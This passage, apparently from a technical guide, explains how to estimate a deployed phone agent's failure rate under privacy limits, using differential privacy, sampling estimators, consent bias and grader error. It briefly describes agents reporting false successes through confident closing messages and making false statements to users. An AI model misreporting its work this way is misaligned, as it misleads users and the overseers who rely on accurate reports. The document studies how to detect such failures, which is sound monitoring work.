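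The figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who classified the incidents with the help of an AI model. Unit tests were bound to score badly, because problems they caught in time never became incidents. The 22 incidents are also not a failure rate, since one incident might spoil a single digest and another might spoil every reply for 13 hours. The study leaves out every failure that was still hidden when it ended, so the failures that went unnoticed longest may be missing.

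## Collecting evidence from devices without exposing users' data

Wu's operator could find hidden failures by reading the system's output, but the example agent's developer has to estimate a failure rate from 100,000 phones without reading the private messages and appointments on them.

### The minimum record

To estimate the rate, the developer needs six things:

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, including apparent successes | Gives the denominator of the failure rate |
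| Release | Keeps two versions of the agent apart |
| Task class | Lets the developer reweight the results to the operational profile |
| Tool calls and end state | Show a grader what the agent did |
| Later undo or correction by the user | Gives evidence that something went wrong |
| Probability of selecting the run | Shows how many runs each selected run represents |

A log that records only errors can't give a failure rate because it omits the total number of runs. Fifty errors could come from 1,000 runs, a rate of 5%, or from 100,000 runs, a rate of 0.05%. The log also omits silent failures, which a grader can find only by examining runs that appeared to succeed.

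The selection probability matters when phones keep some runs more often than others. Suppose they keep every run that a detector flags and 1 in 100 of the rest. Each unflagged run in the log then represents 100 runs, and a developer who gave all logged runs equal weight would overestimate the failure rate.

A grader also needs the user's request, which may be the most private part of the run. Whether the request has to leave the phone depends on where the grading happens.

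### Undo and correction

Users who never file a report may still undo what the agent did. If the agent moves an appointment and the user restores the original date ten minutes later, the agent may have chosen the wrong date, or the user may have changed their mind.

Suppose users of the example agent undo 20% of failed runs and 2% of correct ones. In a week, they undo 2,000 failures and 19,800 correct runs. The undo rate is 2.2%, more than twice the 1% failure rate, even though users left 80% of the failures in place. About 9.2% of undone runs are failures, compared with 1% of all runs, so undos are useful for choosing which runs to grade, but the developer can't count each undo as a failure.

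Data from coding agents are similarly ambiguous. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had opted into public logging. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yet a language model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100.

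A lack of corrections is also hard to interpret. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, but only 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have produced better code in the first case, or users may have checked it less.

When users correct an agent in conversation, software first has to recognize the correction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled the user turns in 109 chatbot conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 35.9% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Praise can mislead too, since some users praised chatbots for going along with requests the chatbots should have refused.

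Changes to a calendar are easier to detect because software can compare the entry with the version the agent left. Late corrections, like late reports, can make a new release look more reliable than it is, so the developer should count only changes made within a fixed period, such as 14 days after each run.

### Where grading can happen

| Place | What the grader can see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
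| On the phone | The request, contacts, calendar and later changes | Battery use; only small models fit |
| In a sealed server environment | Whatever the phone uploads | Special hardware; nobody can reread a disputed run |
| Among people reading donated traces | The full trace, and perhaps the user's own explanation | Staff time; volunteers may be unusual |

When grading happens on the phone, only the resulting label has to leave it. However, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) points out that small on-device models limit the quality of the labels and can slow the phone down.

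Simple checks take much less computation. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, in which a background job has ten seconds to finish and runs at most twice a day. Ten seconds is enough to compare a calendar entry with a tool call, but probably not enough for a language model to study ten runs.

Apple uses a similar comparison to learn what people's emails are about. It sends numerical versions of synthetic messages to phones whose owners share analytics. Each phone reports only which message most closely matches a few recent emails, with privacy protection. An agent developer could send out descriptions of known failures in the same way, but would learn nothing about failures it hadn't described.

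A sealed server environment can run a larger model, but that model has access only to what the phone uploads. Without the contact list, it may be unable to determine that the user knows two people named Anna.

People can resolve cases that a model cannot, especially if they can ask the user what the request meant. But donated traces contain messages from other people, who never agreed to share them. A developer could have a language model remove personal details before people review the traces. Knop and Liu (2025) warn in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that this protection is hard to state formally and may not last as models change.

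Donated traces are also useful for checking the other graders. If people and the sealed model grade the same traces, the developer can measure how often the model is wrong.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Even a total can reveal something about one person. If the number of phones with a failure rises from 41 to 42 when one user joins, anyone who knows who joined learns that the new user's agent failed. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise.

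Let X and X′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether the noise is added on each phone or to the sum of the phones' answers.

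### Adding noise on each phone

In randomized response, each phone answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether one randomly chosen run failed, but sometimes gives the wrong answer on purpose. It answers truthfully with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, p is 73.1%. With a failure rate of 1%, about 27.4% of phones will answer yes, nearly all of them falsely. If r is the share of yes answers, the developer can correct for the false ones with

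θ = (r − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This estimate is right on average but very imprecise. With n phones, its variance is r(1 − r) / [n(2p − 1)²], or about 0.931/n. If every phone sent its true answer, the variance would be θ(1 − θ)/n, or 0.0099/n. The developer therefore needs about 94 times as many phones for the same precision. With all 100,000 of the example agent's phones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.6%, about as wide as with true answers from 1,060 phones.

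### Adding noise to the total

If a trusted system adds up the true answers first, it needs to add noise only once. One phone can change the number of failures by at most one, so the system can use Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. The Laplace distribution is bell-like with a sharp peak. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 failures, however many phones take part. By comparison, chance alone gives the count from 100,000 phones a standard deviation of about 31.

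The table shows standard errors, in percentage points, for a true failure rate of 1% and one run per phone:

| Phones in group | No noise | Noise on the total, ε = 1 | Noise on each phone, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 3.05 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 6.82 |

For 200 phones whose owners use the agent in Welsh, the developer expects only two failures, so adding noise to the total is a noticeable problem. Adding noise on each phone makes the estimate useless. But even without noise, 200 runs are too few to measure a rate near 1%.

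Small groups can also vanish from the results. Meta's system drops any group whose phone count, after noise is added, falls below a threshold. If "failed calendar edits in Welsh" is a separate group, this rule removes failures before successes. With a threshold of 20 and a failure rate of 1%, about 2,000 phones would have to take part before the expected number of failures reached the threshold. The developer should instead make "calendar edits in Welsh" the group and have each phone send a 1 for a failure or a 0 for a success, so that the threshold applies to all the phones in the group.

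Rare kinds of failure are harder to discover while protecting users' data. Apple adds enough noise to its data on custom emoji requests that a term becomes discoverable only after hundreds of people have used it. With the same setting, a new kind of agent failure that affected 50 people would probably stay hidden.

Sending more than one run per phone requires more noise. If each phone reported all ten of its weekly runs, it could change the count by up to ten, and the noise would need a standard deviation of about 14 failures. Capping each phone's contribution limits the noise but hides clustered failures. If 1,000 phones failed on all ten runs, a cap of one failure per phone would reduce the count from 10,000 to 1,000. Google's system can choose caps automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of contributions. This is risky when a few phones account for most failures. Reporting only one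 run per phone avoids the problem.

Privacy losses also add up. Knop and Liu explain that two analyses at a given ε can total 2ε, so 52 weekly failure counts at ε = 1 could total ε = 52. To keep the year's total at 1 under this simple rule, the developer would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 74 failures to each weekly count. With one run from each of the example agent's phones, that noise would raise the weekly count's standard deviation from 31 to 80. Meta's system limits the loss from each query rather than the total.

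Tests of Meta's system on nearly 100 million Android phones confirm that it matters where the noise is added. Srinivas and colleagues sorted network delays into 51 ranges and added noise at ε = 1. Adding it to the total had almost no visible effect, but adding it on each phone gave an error of about 0.02, meaning that the share of delays in some combination of ranges was off by two percentage points. That may be tolerable for network delays, but it is twice the example agent's failure rate. The error would be smaller for a yes-or-no question than for 51 ranges.

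### Google's sealed environment

Adding noise to the total requires a system that can handle the true answers without exposing them. Google's confidential federated analytics does this with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator. They can also prove to a phone which program they are running.

Google first used the method in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to discover new words that many people type. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) compares it with an earlier method that added noise on each phone. The earlier method had a weak guarantee of ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. It took weeks and often found no new words in languages with few users. The new method has ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per phone per week and found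 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

In October 2025, Google announced a version that can analyze free text. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. It works as follows:

1. The phone selects some transcripts to upload, but only if the user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone."
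2. The phone checks that its encryption key comes from a published program running in a trusted execution environment. It then encrypts each transcript and attaches a policy that lists the permitted processing steps and privacy settings.
3. Google's servers store the encrypted transcript. The key service releases the decryption key only to a permitted program in another trusted execution environment.
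4. Inside that environment, Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, reads one transcript at a time and assigns it a topic, such as "reminder." The software resets the model's state after each transcript.
5. A second program counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy totals. The key service keeps track of which uploads have been used, because repeated analyses could average the noise away.

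An agent developer could replace the question about topics with one about whether the run did what the user asked. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest something similar for rating Recorder's summaries, but they report only topic classification. In June 2026, Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* still listed automatic rating among the analyses that faster hardware would make possible.

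At that point, Google's production system used only ordinary processors and the 4-billion-parameter model, and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. A batch that size would cover one run from each of the example agent's phones, but a model that small may be poor at judging whether an agent did what its user meant.

The published Recorder totals have an ε of 1 per user. However, Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so the guarantee holds per user only if each phone uploads once in the period. If a phone uploaded ten runs separately at ε = 1, its owner's protection could weaken to about ε = 10.

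The seal is also imperfect. An attacker might learn something from the size of the encrypted files, the timing of the processing or patterns of memory access. The system erases keys after a set time, but outsiders cannot verify that it does so on schedule.

### Zero-trust aggregation

A second Google system, announced in May 2026, depends less on hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting each one. Each phone sends one message, and a small committee of other phones then helps decrypt the total, which already includes added noise. The server software runs in a trusted execution environment, but breaking into that environment would not by itself expose any one user's data.

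With a single-message protocol, phones don't have to stay online through several rounds, as earlier protocols required. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten phones check in each second. Gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first ones may have gone offline by then. To add up lists of 100,000 numbers, Willow's single-message protocol needed less than 500 kilobytes of upload per phone and 407 milliseconds of server computation. A table of failures by task and release would be far shorter. Willow's privacy depends on a majority of the committee being honest.

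Zero-trust aggregation suits a developer who already has a reliable way to check runs on the phone, because the server can only add up numbers and can't read a run to grade it. Gascón and Raykova name the real-world error rate as one thing developers need to know. A total can supply that rate only if each phone can detect which of its runs failed. Otherwise, the phones will send zeros for silent failures, as if those runs had succeeded.

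Google announced that SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content, will use the system. The announcement did not include a value for ε.

### Phones that never answer

Phones report at different times, and some never do. In Meta's tests, the system had collected about 85% of the available data after 16 hours, 90% after 24 hours and over 96% after four days. The last data came from less active phones. If the first 90% of runs collected had a failure rate of 0.9% and the remaining 10% a rate of 1.9%, a developer who stopped after a day would report 0.9% instead of the overall 1%.

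Srinivas and colleagues do not expect to reach 100%, because some phones go offline for good or lose their stored data. This could be a larger problem for agents, since a user who reinstalls a misbehaving agent may erase the evidence.

Apple and the Google Recorder team collect this kind of data only from users who have agreed to share it. If those users differ from the rest, their failure rate gives only a range for the rate among all users. Neither collecting data for longer nor using differential privacy corrects for this difference.

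### Models that send nothing back

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may receive no field data. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows people to modify the model and doesn't require them to report how they use it. Meta can count downloads, but these are only a rough measure of use.

Researchers may not even know which release of a model a device is running. Hugging Face demonstrates how Muse Glimmer can find or create a compressed copy of itself and start it on the user's computer. The demonstration's instructions require the model to record the repository, revision, file names and compression method. Any field study would need the same details, because two people who say they use Muse Glimmer may have different files, prompts and tools.

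One option is to recruit volunteers to install a logger. *SWE-chat* shows that this can produce detailed records, but its volunteers were early adopters, and about 69% of the data came from a single coding agent, Claude Code. The logger can also miss sessions that users abandoned. The logged sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned, missed by the logger and given a score of zero.

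A developer can reduce these problems by inviting randomly chosen app users to volunteer and recording how many decline. The logger should also count runs whose content a volunteer withholds, so that private tasks are still included in the total number of runs.

Companies that build products on the model are another source of evidence. A company that hosts Muse Glimmer can log requests and tool calls, and the app's maker may be able to see the end state and later corrections. These companies could share noisy counts with Meta without sharing the runs.

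Combining deployers' failure rates requires the number of runs behind each rate. If one deployer has a failure rate of 0.5% over 900,000 runs and another has 3% over 100,000, their combined rate is 0.75%, not the simple average of 1.75%. The combined rate still leaves out people who run the model privately, and neither deployer's logs record how many private runs there are or how often they fail.

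## Drawing a sample of runs to audit

The example agent makes a million runs a week, and graders might check 3,000 of them. Those 3,000 can give a useful estimate of the failure rate if they are drawn at random and the phones' owners agree to share them. Suppose for now that every owner agrees and that the graders never mislabel a run.

### Why the reporting probability drops out

If software draws 3,000 of the week's runs at random, each run has a 0.3% chance of selection, whether its user complained or noticed nothing. The expected share of failures in the sample is therefore θ, and the developer doesn't need to know the reporting probability, ρ, to estimate it.

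Suppose the graders find 30 failures, a rate of 1.0%. The Wilson interval, which works better for rare events than the textbook "plus or minus two standard errors," is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 0.70% to 1.42%. The 500 weekly reports were compatible with any failure rate from 0.05% upward.

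The width of the interval depends on the number of graded runs and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Cox (2023), in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*, makes this point about usage data from the Go programming language. About 16,000 reports measure any share to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, even with a billion installations. Sampling error is smaller for rare events, so 16,000 graded runs would measure a failure rate of 1% to within about 0.2 points at the same confidence.

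Small reviews are better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a close reading of about 100 runs to work out the categories of failure, but warns that this cannot give a stable estimate of a low failure rate. If θ is 1%, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of containing no failures.

### Several runs from one phone

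A random draw of 3,000 runs from 100,000 phones rarely picks the same phone twice. But it may be easier to recruit 300 volunteers and grade ten runs from each. If failures cluster on certain phones, those 3,000 runs contain less information. The loss is given by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per phone and r is the intra-device correlation, which measures how alike the outcomes on one phone are. It is 0 if failures strike at random and 1 if each phone either always fails or never does. At an r of 0.1, a phone that fails on one run has about an 11% chance of failing on another, compared with 1% for runs in general.

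With ten runs per phone and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones. The 95% interval widens to roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. If r were 1, as it would be if a corrupted memory file spoiled every run on a phone, the 3,000 runs would be equivalent to only 300.

Taking one run from each of 3,000 phones avoids the problem, but it gives light and heavy users equal weight. To estimate a rate per run, the developer has to weight each sampled run by the number of runs its phone made. Firefox data show how much the weighting can matter. *Analysis Gotchas*, a guide to that data, reports that in one test version, browsers set as the default made up only about 46% of installations but sent 63% of the records.

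### Grading risky runs more often

In a random sample, graders spend most of their time on correct runs. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the example agent's runs, and these contain 60% of the failures. Then 6,000 of the 50,000 flagged runs fail (12%), compared with 4,000 of the other 950,000 (0.42%). The developer can grade a larger share of the flagged runs than of the rest, estimate the number of failures in each group and add the two estimates.

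The table shows what happens when the developer divides 3,000 labels between the groups in different ways:

| Flagged runs graded | Unflagged runs graded | Failures expected in sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,850 | 30 | 0.18 |
| 627 | 2,373 | 85 | 0.14 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 186 | 0.16 |
| 2,700 | 300 | 325 | 0.36 |

The split in the first row matches the groups' shares of all runs and is barely more precise than a simple random sample, whose standard error is also 0.18 points. The second row is the best split, known as Neyman allocation. It gives each group labels in proportion to its share of runs multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate.

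Even the best split reduces the standard error only from 0.18 to 0.14 points, which a random sample of about 4,900 runs would also achieve. The gain is small because 40% of the failures are scattered among the unflagged runs. Each graded run in that group represents about 400 runs, so the ten failures graders expect to find there stand for 4,000 and account for most of the uncertainty. If the flagged runs contained 90% of the failures instead of 60%, the best split would cut the standard error to 0.09 points.

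A sample with more failures does not always give a more precise estimate, as the last row of the table shows. Graders would find about 325 failures in that sample, but the estimate would be half as precise as one from a random sample with 30. Each unflagged run in the sample would represent about 3,170 others, so a single failure among the unflagged runs would add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate. Graders would also have a 28% chance of finding no failures among those runs, and the estimate would then be about 0.6%.

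The developer needs the groups' failure rates to calculate the best split, but can't learn those rates without labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring for this reason. In this example, a rough guess from the previous week's audit would be enough, because grading anywhere from 300 to 1,000 flagged runs keeps the standard error at about 0.15 points.

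Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine grouping with a risk score that makes some cases within each group more likely to be picked. They tested the method on six data sets, including 342,035 decisions by a proprietary classifier that was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 labels, the mean squared error was about a sixth of that from random sampling. Grouping alone reduced it by a factor of 2.6, and the risk score alone by a factor of 4.2. For the example agent, the best split reduces the mean squared error by a factor of only 1.6.

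A poor score can make sampling less effective. On a breast cancer data set with 50 labels, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. The best results come from settings selected from a larger set of trials, so a developer's first attempt may gain less. Uncertainty is also a natural guide to a classifier's errors, but it may be less useful for small models, which can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

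Sampling probabilities chosen to measure one quantity may be far from ideal for another, as *Unequal probability sampling*, an online textbook chapter, points out. If the detector spots wrong dates well but misses private messages sent to the wrong person, favoring flagged runs leaves fewer labels for the more serious failure.

### The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator

A risk score can give every run its own chance of selection. Let pᵢ be the chance that any one draw picks run i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that run failed and 0 if it didn't. After n draws, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of the total number of failures is

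(1/n) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where the sum covers the runs drawn. Dividing by the total number of runs gives θ. A run that was half as likely to be picked counts twice as much.

The estimate is right on average because the probabilities cancel. A draw picks run i with probability pᵢ and then adds yᵢ/pᵢ, so the run's expected contribution is pᵢ × yᵢ/pᵢ = yᵢ. Adding these contributions over all runs gives the true number of failures. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates this with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat and have selection probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Estimates from two draws range from 30 to 50, but their probability-weighted average is 42, the true total.

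A bad risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every run has some chance of selection. If graders saw only flagged runs, they could estimate the 6,000 failures in that group, but no weighting could recover the 4,000 among the unflagged runs. The estimated θ would stay at 0.6% even if unflagged runs started failing much more often.

The Hansen-Hurwitz formula assumes that each draw is made from the full list of runs. When the runs are on users' phones, each phone can instead randomly select from its own runs, with a probability of 1 in 80 for flagged runs and 1 in 400 for others. This yields a sample of 3,000 runs on average. The developer then uses the closely related Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides 1 by the selection probability recorded for each sampled failure and adds up the results.

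### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this approach every day for more than a year to measure how much content breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content on a given day. Each item's sampling weight is

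w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ν and γ control how strongly each one counts. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. The small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in the draw, and items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

A language model labels the sampled items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy. The system uses the Hansen-Hurwitz method to estimate violating views and total views from the same draws, then divides the first by the second. It publishes the result with a 95% confidence interval. Because the system stores each sampled item's views by country and by part of the site, the same sample also provides estimates for those segments.

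Using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the estimates are.

Dobi and colleagues show in a simulation how far to push the weighting. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At a γ of 4, violating items made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items with enormous weights dominated the result. Pinterest watches for this with the effective sample size,

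(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the weight of each sampled item in the estimate. For the example agent, it is about 2,600 at the best split and only 330 when 2,700 of the 3,000 labels go to flagged runs.

The effective sample size does not reveal every loss of precision. In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score steadily less accurate, as might happen when a model goes out of date. The estimates stayed unbiased and the effective sample size hardly changed, but the interval widened by up to 63% because the sample contained fewer violating items. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found.

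Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, as one would expect if reporting probabilities vary.

### What carries over to agents

An agent developer can adopt the known selection probabilities, the minimum set on them, and both diagnostics. The same goes for the rule that a risk score can help choose which items to label but is never used as the label.

Labeling is less efficient for agent runs than for Pinterest images. One label on a popular image covers thousands of views, so weighting the sample by views makes each label cover more views. Every agent run is different, so one label covers only one run. Pinterest also has the images and the complete list of views on its own servers. Its graders can usually judge an image by looking at it, whereas an agent's grader may need to know which Anna the user meant.

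Scale also affects how small a change an audit can detect. Pinterest's typical designs can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence. With 3,000 labels a week at the best split, the example agent's developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.56 points, such as a rise in θ from 1% to nearly 1.6%.

Labeling more runs won't always improve the estimate. Dobi and colleagues found that day-to-day swings in many policy areas came more from labeling quality and shifts in topics than from sampling error. Grading errors could similarly outweigh the gain from a larger sample of agent runs.

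### When users decline to take part

Pinterest doesn't need its users' permission for each view it samples, but the example agent's developer has to ask. Suppose 30% of phones consent and fail on 1% of runs. If c is the consenting share, the rate for the whole fleet is

θ = c × θ(consenting) + (1 − c) × θ(declining)

If the other 70% of phones never fail, θ is 0.3 × 1% = 0.3%. If they fail on every run, θ is 70.3%. Economists call these worst-case bounds. Grading more runs from consenting phones doesn't narrow them, because none of those runs come from the other 70%. Even with 95% consent, the bounds would be 0.95% and 5.95%, which is a wide range for such a rare event.

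Real consent rates can be much lower than 30%. In 2011, Mozilla asked testers of early Firefox versions to share performance data, and fewer than 3% agreed. Cox had heard of rates as low as a few percent and would have been "thrilled" with 20% for Go.

Cox argues that if 10,000 visible systems all work properly, a problem affecting even 5% of all systems is incredibly unlikely. That holds only if consent to telemetry is unrelated to the problem. Cox acknowledges this condition for telemetry in general, and notes that people who install Go through a package manager may be less likely to be asked for consent. A fault confined to those installations could be common among them and still not show up in the data.

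The developer can make a more plausible assumption than that every declining phone fails on every run. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) assumes that the average among unseen units differs by at most K from the average among those seen. If K is one percentage point, declining phones fail on 0% to 2% of runs, and θ is between 0.3% and 1.7%. If K is two points, the upper limit on θ is 2.4%.

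The developer can't estimate K from the data, but can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. For θ to exceed 2%, the declining phones would have to fail on more than 2.4% of runs, about two and a half times the rate on consenting phones. People who know the product can then argue about whether a difference that large is plausible.

### What reweighting assumes

A more common remedy is to reweight the consenting phones so that they resemble the fleet. Suppose half of the agent's users are new, but new users make up only a fifth of those who consent. On consenting phones, the failure rate is 2% for new users and 0.75% for experienced ones, or 1% overall. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the estimate to about 1.4%.

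This is correct only if the agent fails as often for new users who declined as for new users who agreed, and likewise for experienced users. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random." It would be false if some people declined because the agent had already sent a private message to the wrong person. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), which is about election polls, treats the assumption as an extreme case in which K is exactly zero within every group. It says weighting is useless if nothing is known about the people who didn't respond.

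Companies can sometimes test whether volunteers resemble other users by comparing them on a quantity known for everyone. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) compared volunteers' start-up times with those of almost all Firefox installations, which reported them automatically, and found no significant difference. An agent developer could compare consenting phones with the rest on release, language and phone model. But a match on such measures doesn't show that failure rates match, and *Analysis Gotchas* calls the group that opts in through Firefox's settings "useless for analysis."

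Reweighting can make a survey estimate less accurate. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compared participants in a Norwegian survey about the Covid-19 lockdown with the full population, using Statistics Norway's employment and earnings records. Among participants offered the largest incentives, the share who had lost their jobs was 2.1 points too high. Reweighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling increased the error to 4.6 points. The worst-case bounds for employment before the lockdown contained the true value of 57%, but they ranged from 30% to 83%.

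### Testing for consent bias with a random reward

Dutz and colleagues also show how to detect this kind of bias without records on everyone. The survey randomly offered people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Random assignment made the groups alike, so if taking part had nothing to do with the answers, participants in each group should have given similar answers on average. Instead, 7.5% of participants in the group offered nothing had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the group offered the most.

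An agent developer could do the same. Suppose half of the phones, chosen at random, get a plain request, and 30% consent with a failure rate of 1.0%. The other half are also offered a month of free storage, and 40% consent with a failure rate of 1.3%. If everyone who would join without the reward would also join with it, the extra 10% of phones have a failure rate of

(0.40 × 1.3% − 0.30 × 1.0%) / (0.40 − 0.30) = 2.2%

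The reward therefore revealed a group of more reluctant users whose agents fail more than twice as often. This conclusion also depends on the reward not changing how people use the agent.

For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.3%, the developer would have to grade about 20,000 runs from each half. The test also works only if the reward changes how many people take part. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomly varied its title, questionnaire, advance postcard and the visibility of its cash incentive. None of this had a clear effect on response, so the researchers couldn't use it to correct for bias.

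A difference between the two halves is evidence of bias, but there may be bias even if they match. The developer still has no runs from the 60% of users who declined even with the reward, and on their own the two halves narrow the worst-case bounds only to 0.5% and 60.5%. A higher consent rate also doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth. In Norway, the largest incentives raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%, but participants' average earnings before the lockdown went from 18% to 30% above the population average.

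Extending the trend from reluctant users to those who refused is also risky. Dutz and colleagues found that incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. They concluded that some people had seen the invitation and turned it down, while others had never seen it, and that the two groups had different employment outcomes. A model that separated the groups gave narrower bounds than existing methods, and these were closer to the truth. An agent's users probably divide similarly into those who tap "no" and those who never open the request.

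The developer should therefore record every request and response, with dates, not just the final answer. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show that this history can be used to correct for nonresponse, and that randomly varying how many requests each person receives is not enough when responses depend on timing. Timing could easily matter for an agent, since a user may be less willing to share data in the week after the agent makes a visible mistake.

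## Grading the sample and correcting the grader's errors

When failures are rare, a grader's mistakes can outnumber them. A random sample of 3,000 of the example agent's runs contains about 30 failures. A grader that catches every one but also marks 1% of the correct runs as failures will count about 60, which doubles the estimate of θ. The developer therefore needs to know how often the grader misses failures and how often it marks correct runs as failures.

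### Four ways to label a run

| Method | Silent failures it can see | Silent failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the end state against the request | A wrong date, a reminder never set | False statements to the user; a wrong choice that fits a vague request |
| Human review | Most failures that leave a trace, including misread requests | Errors missing from the record; details spread over a long run |
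| A larger model as grader | False statements and contradictions in the log | Confident claims of success; errors it would make itself |
| Re-running the task on a stronger model | Choices that the stronger model makes differently | Errors that both models make |

Benchmarks can check the end state exactly, since their designers specified the right answer and gave the checker full access to the records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a deployed system may lack that access. The system also has to work out the right end state from the request, which is hard if the request is vague.

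An agent can also reach a correct end state through a bad procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted customer-service runs as successes only if the agent had also followed the rules. Under this stricter criterion, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. Under the example agent's grading rule, a skipped confirmation that did no harm is not a failure, so a developer who wants to count it as one would have to say so in the rule.

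People handle vague requests better, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often turn to a larger model.

Advani tested five language models as graders on 295 of the simulated customer-service runs. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The graders treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes, while the best language model caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC dropped below 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. All five language models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

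The information a grader is given may matter more than its capability. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best grader without the source document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (the average of its accuracy on good and bad cases), while the worst grader with the document reached 0.775. For the example agent, the contact list and calendar are the equivalent of the source document.

Wording the grading rule precisely also helps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common mistakes: accepting partial evidence as full success, which lowers a grader's sensitivity to failures, and adding requirements that the rule does not contain, which raises its false-positive rate.

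Re-running a task on a stronger model gives a second answer to compare with the first. As with repeated sampling, the software has to simulate the tools. Two differently worded messages can both be right, so a difference does not prove failure.

The stronger model should start from the original request, not from the agent's partial work. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher model continue 85 failed attempts by its student, on problems that the teacher could usually solve. As the teacher received more of the student's work, its success rate fell from 82% to 29%, and the rate at which it ended with the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

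### The Rogan-Gladen correction

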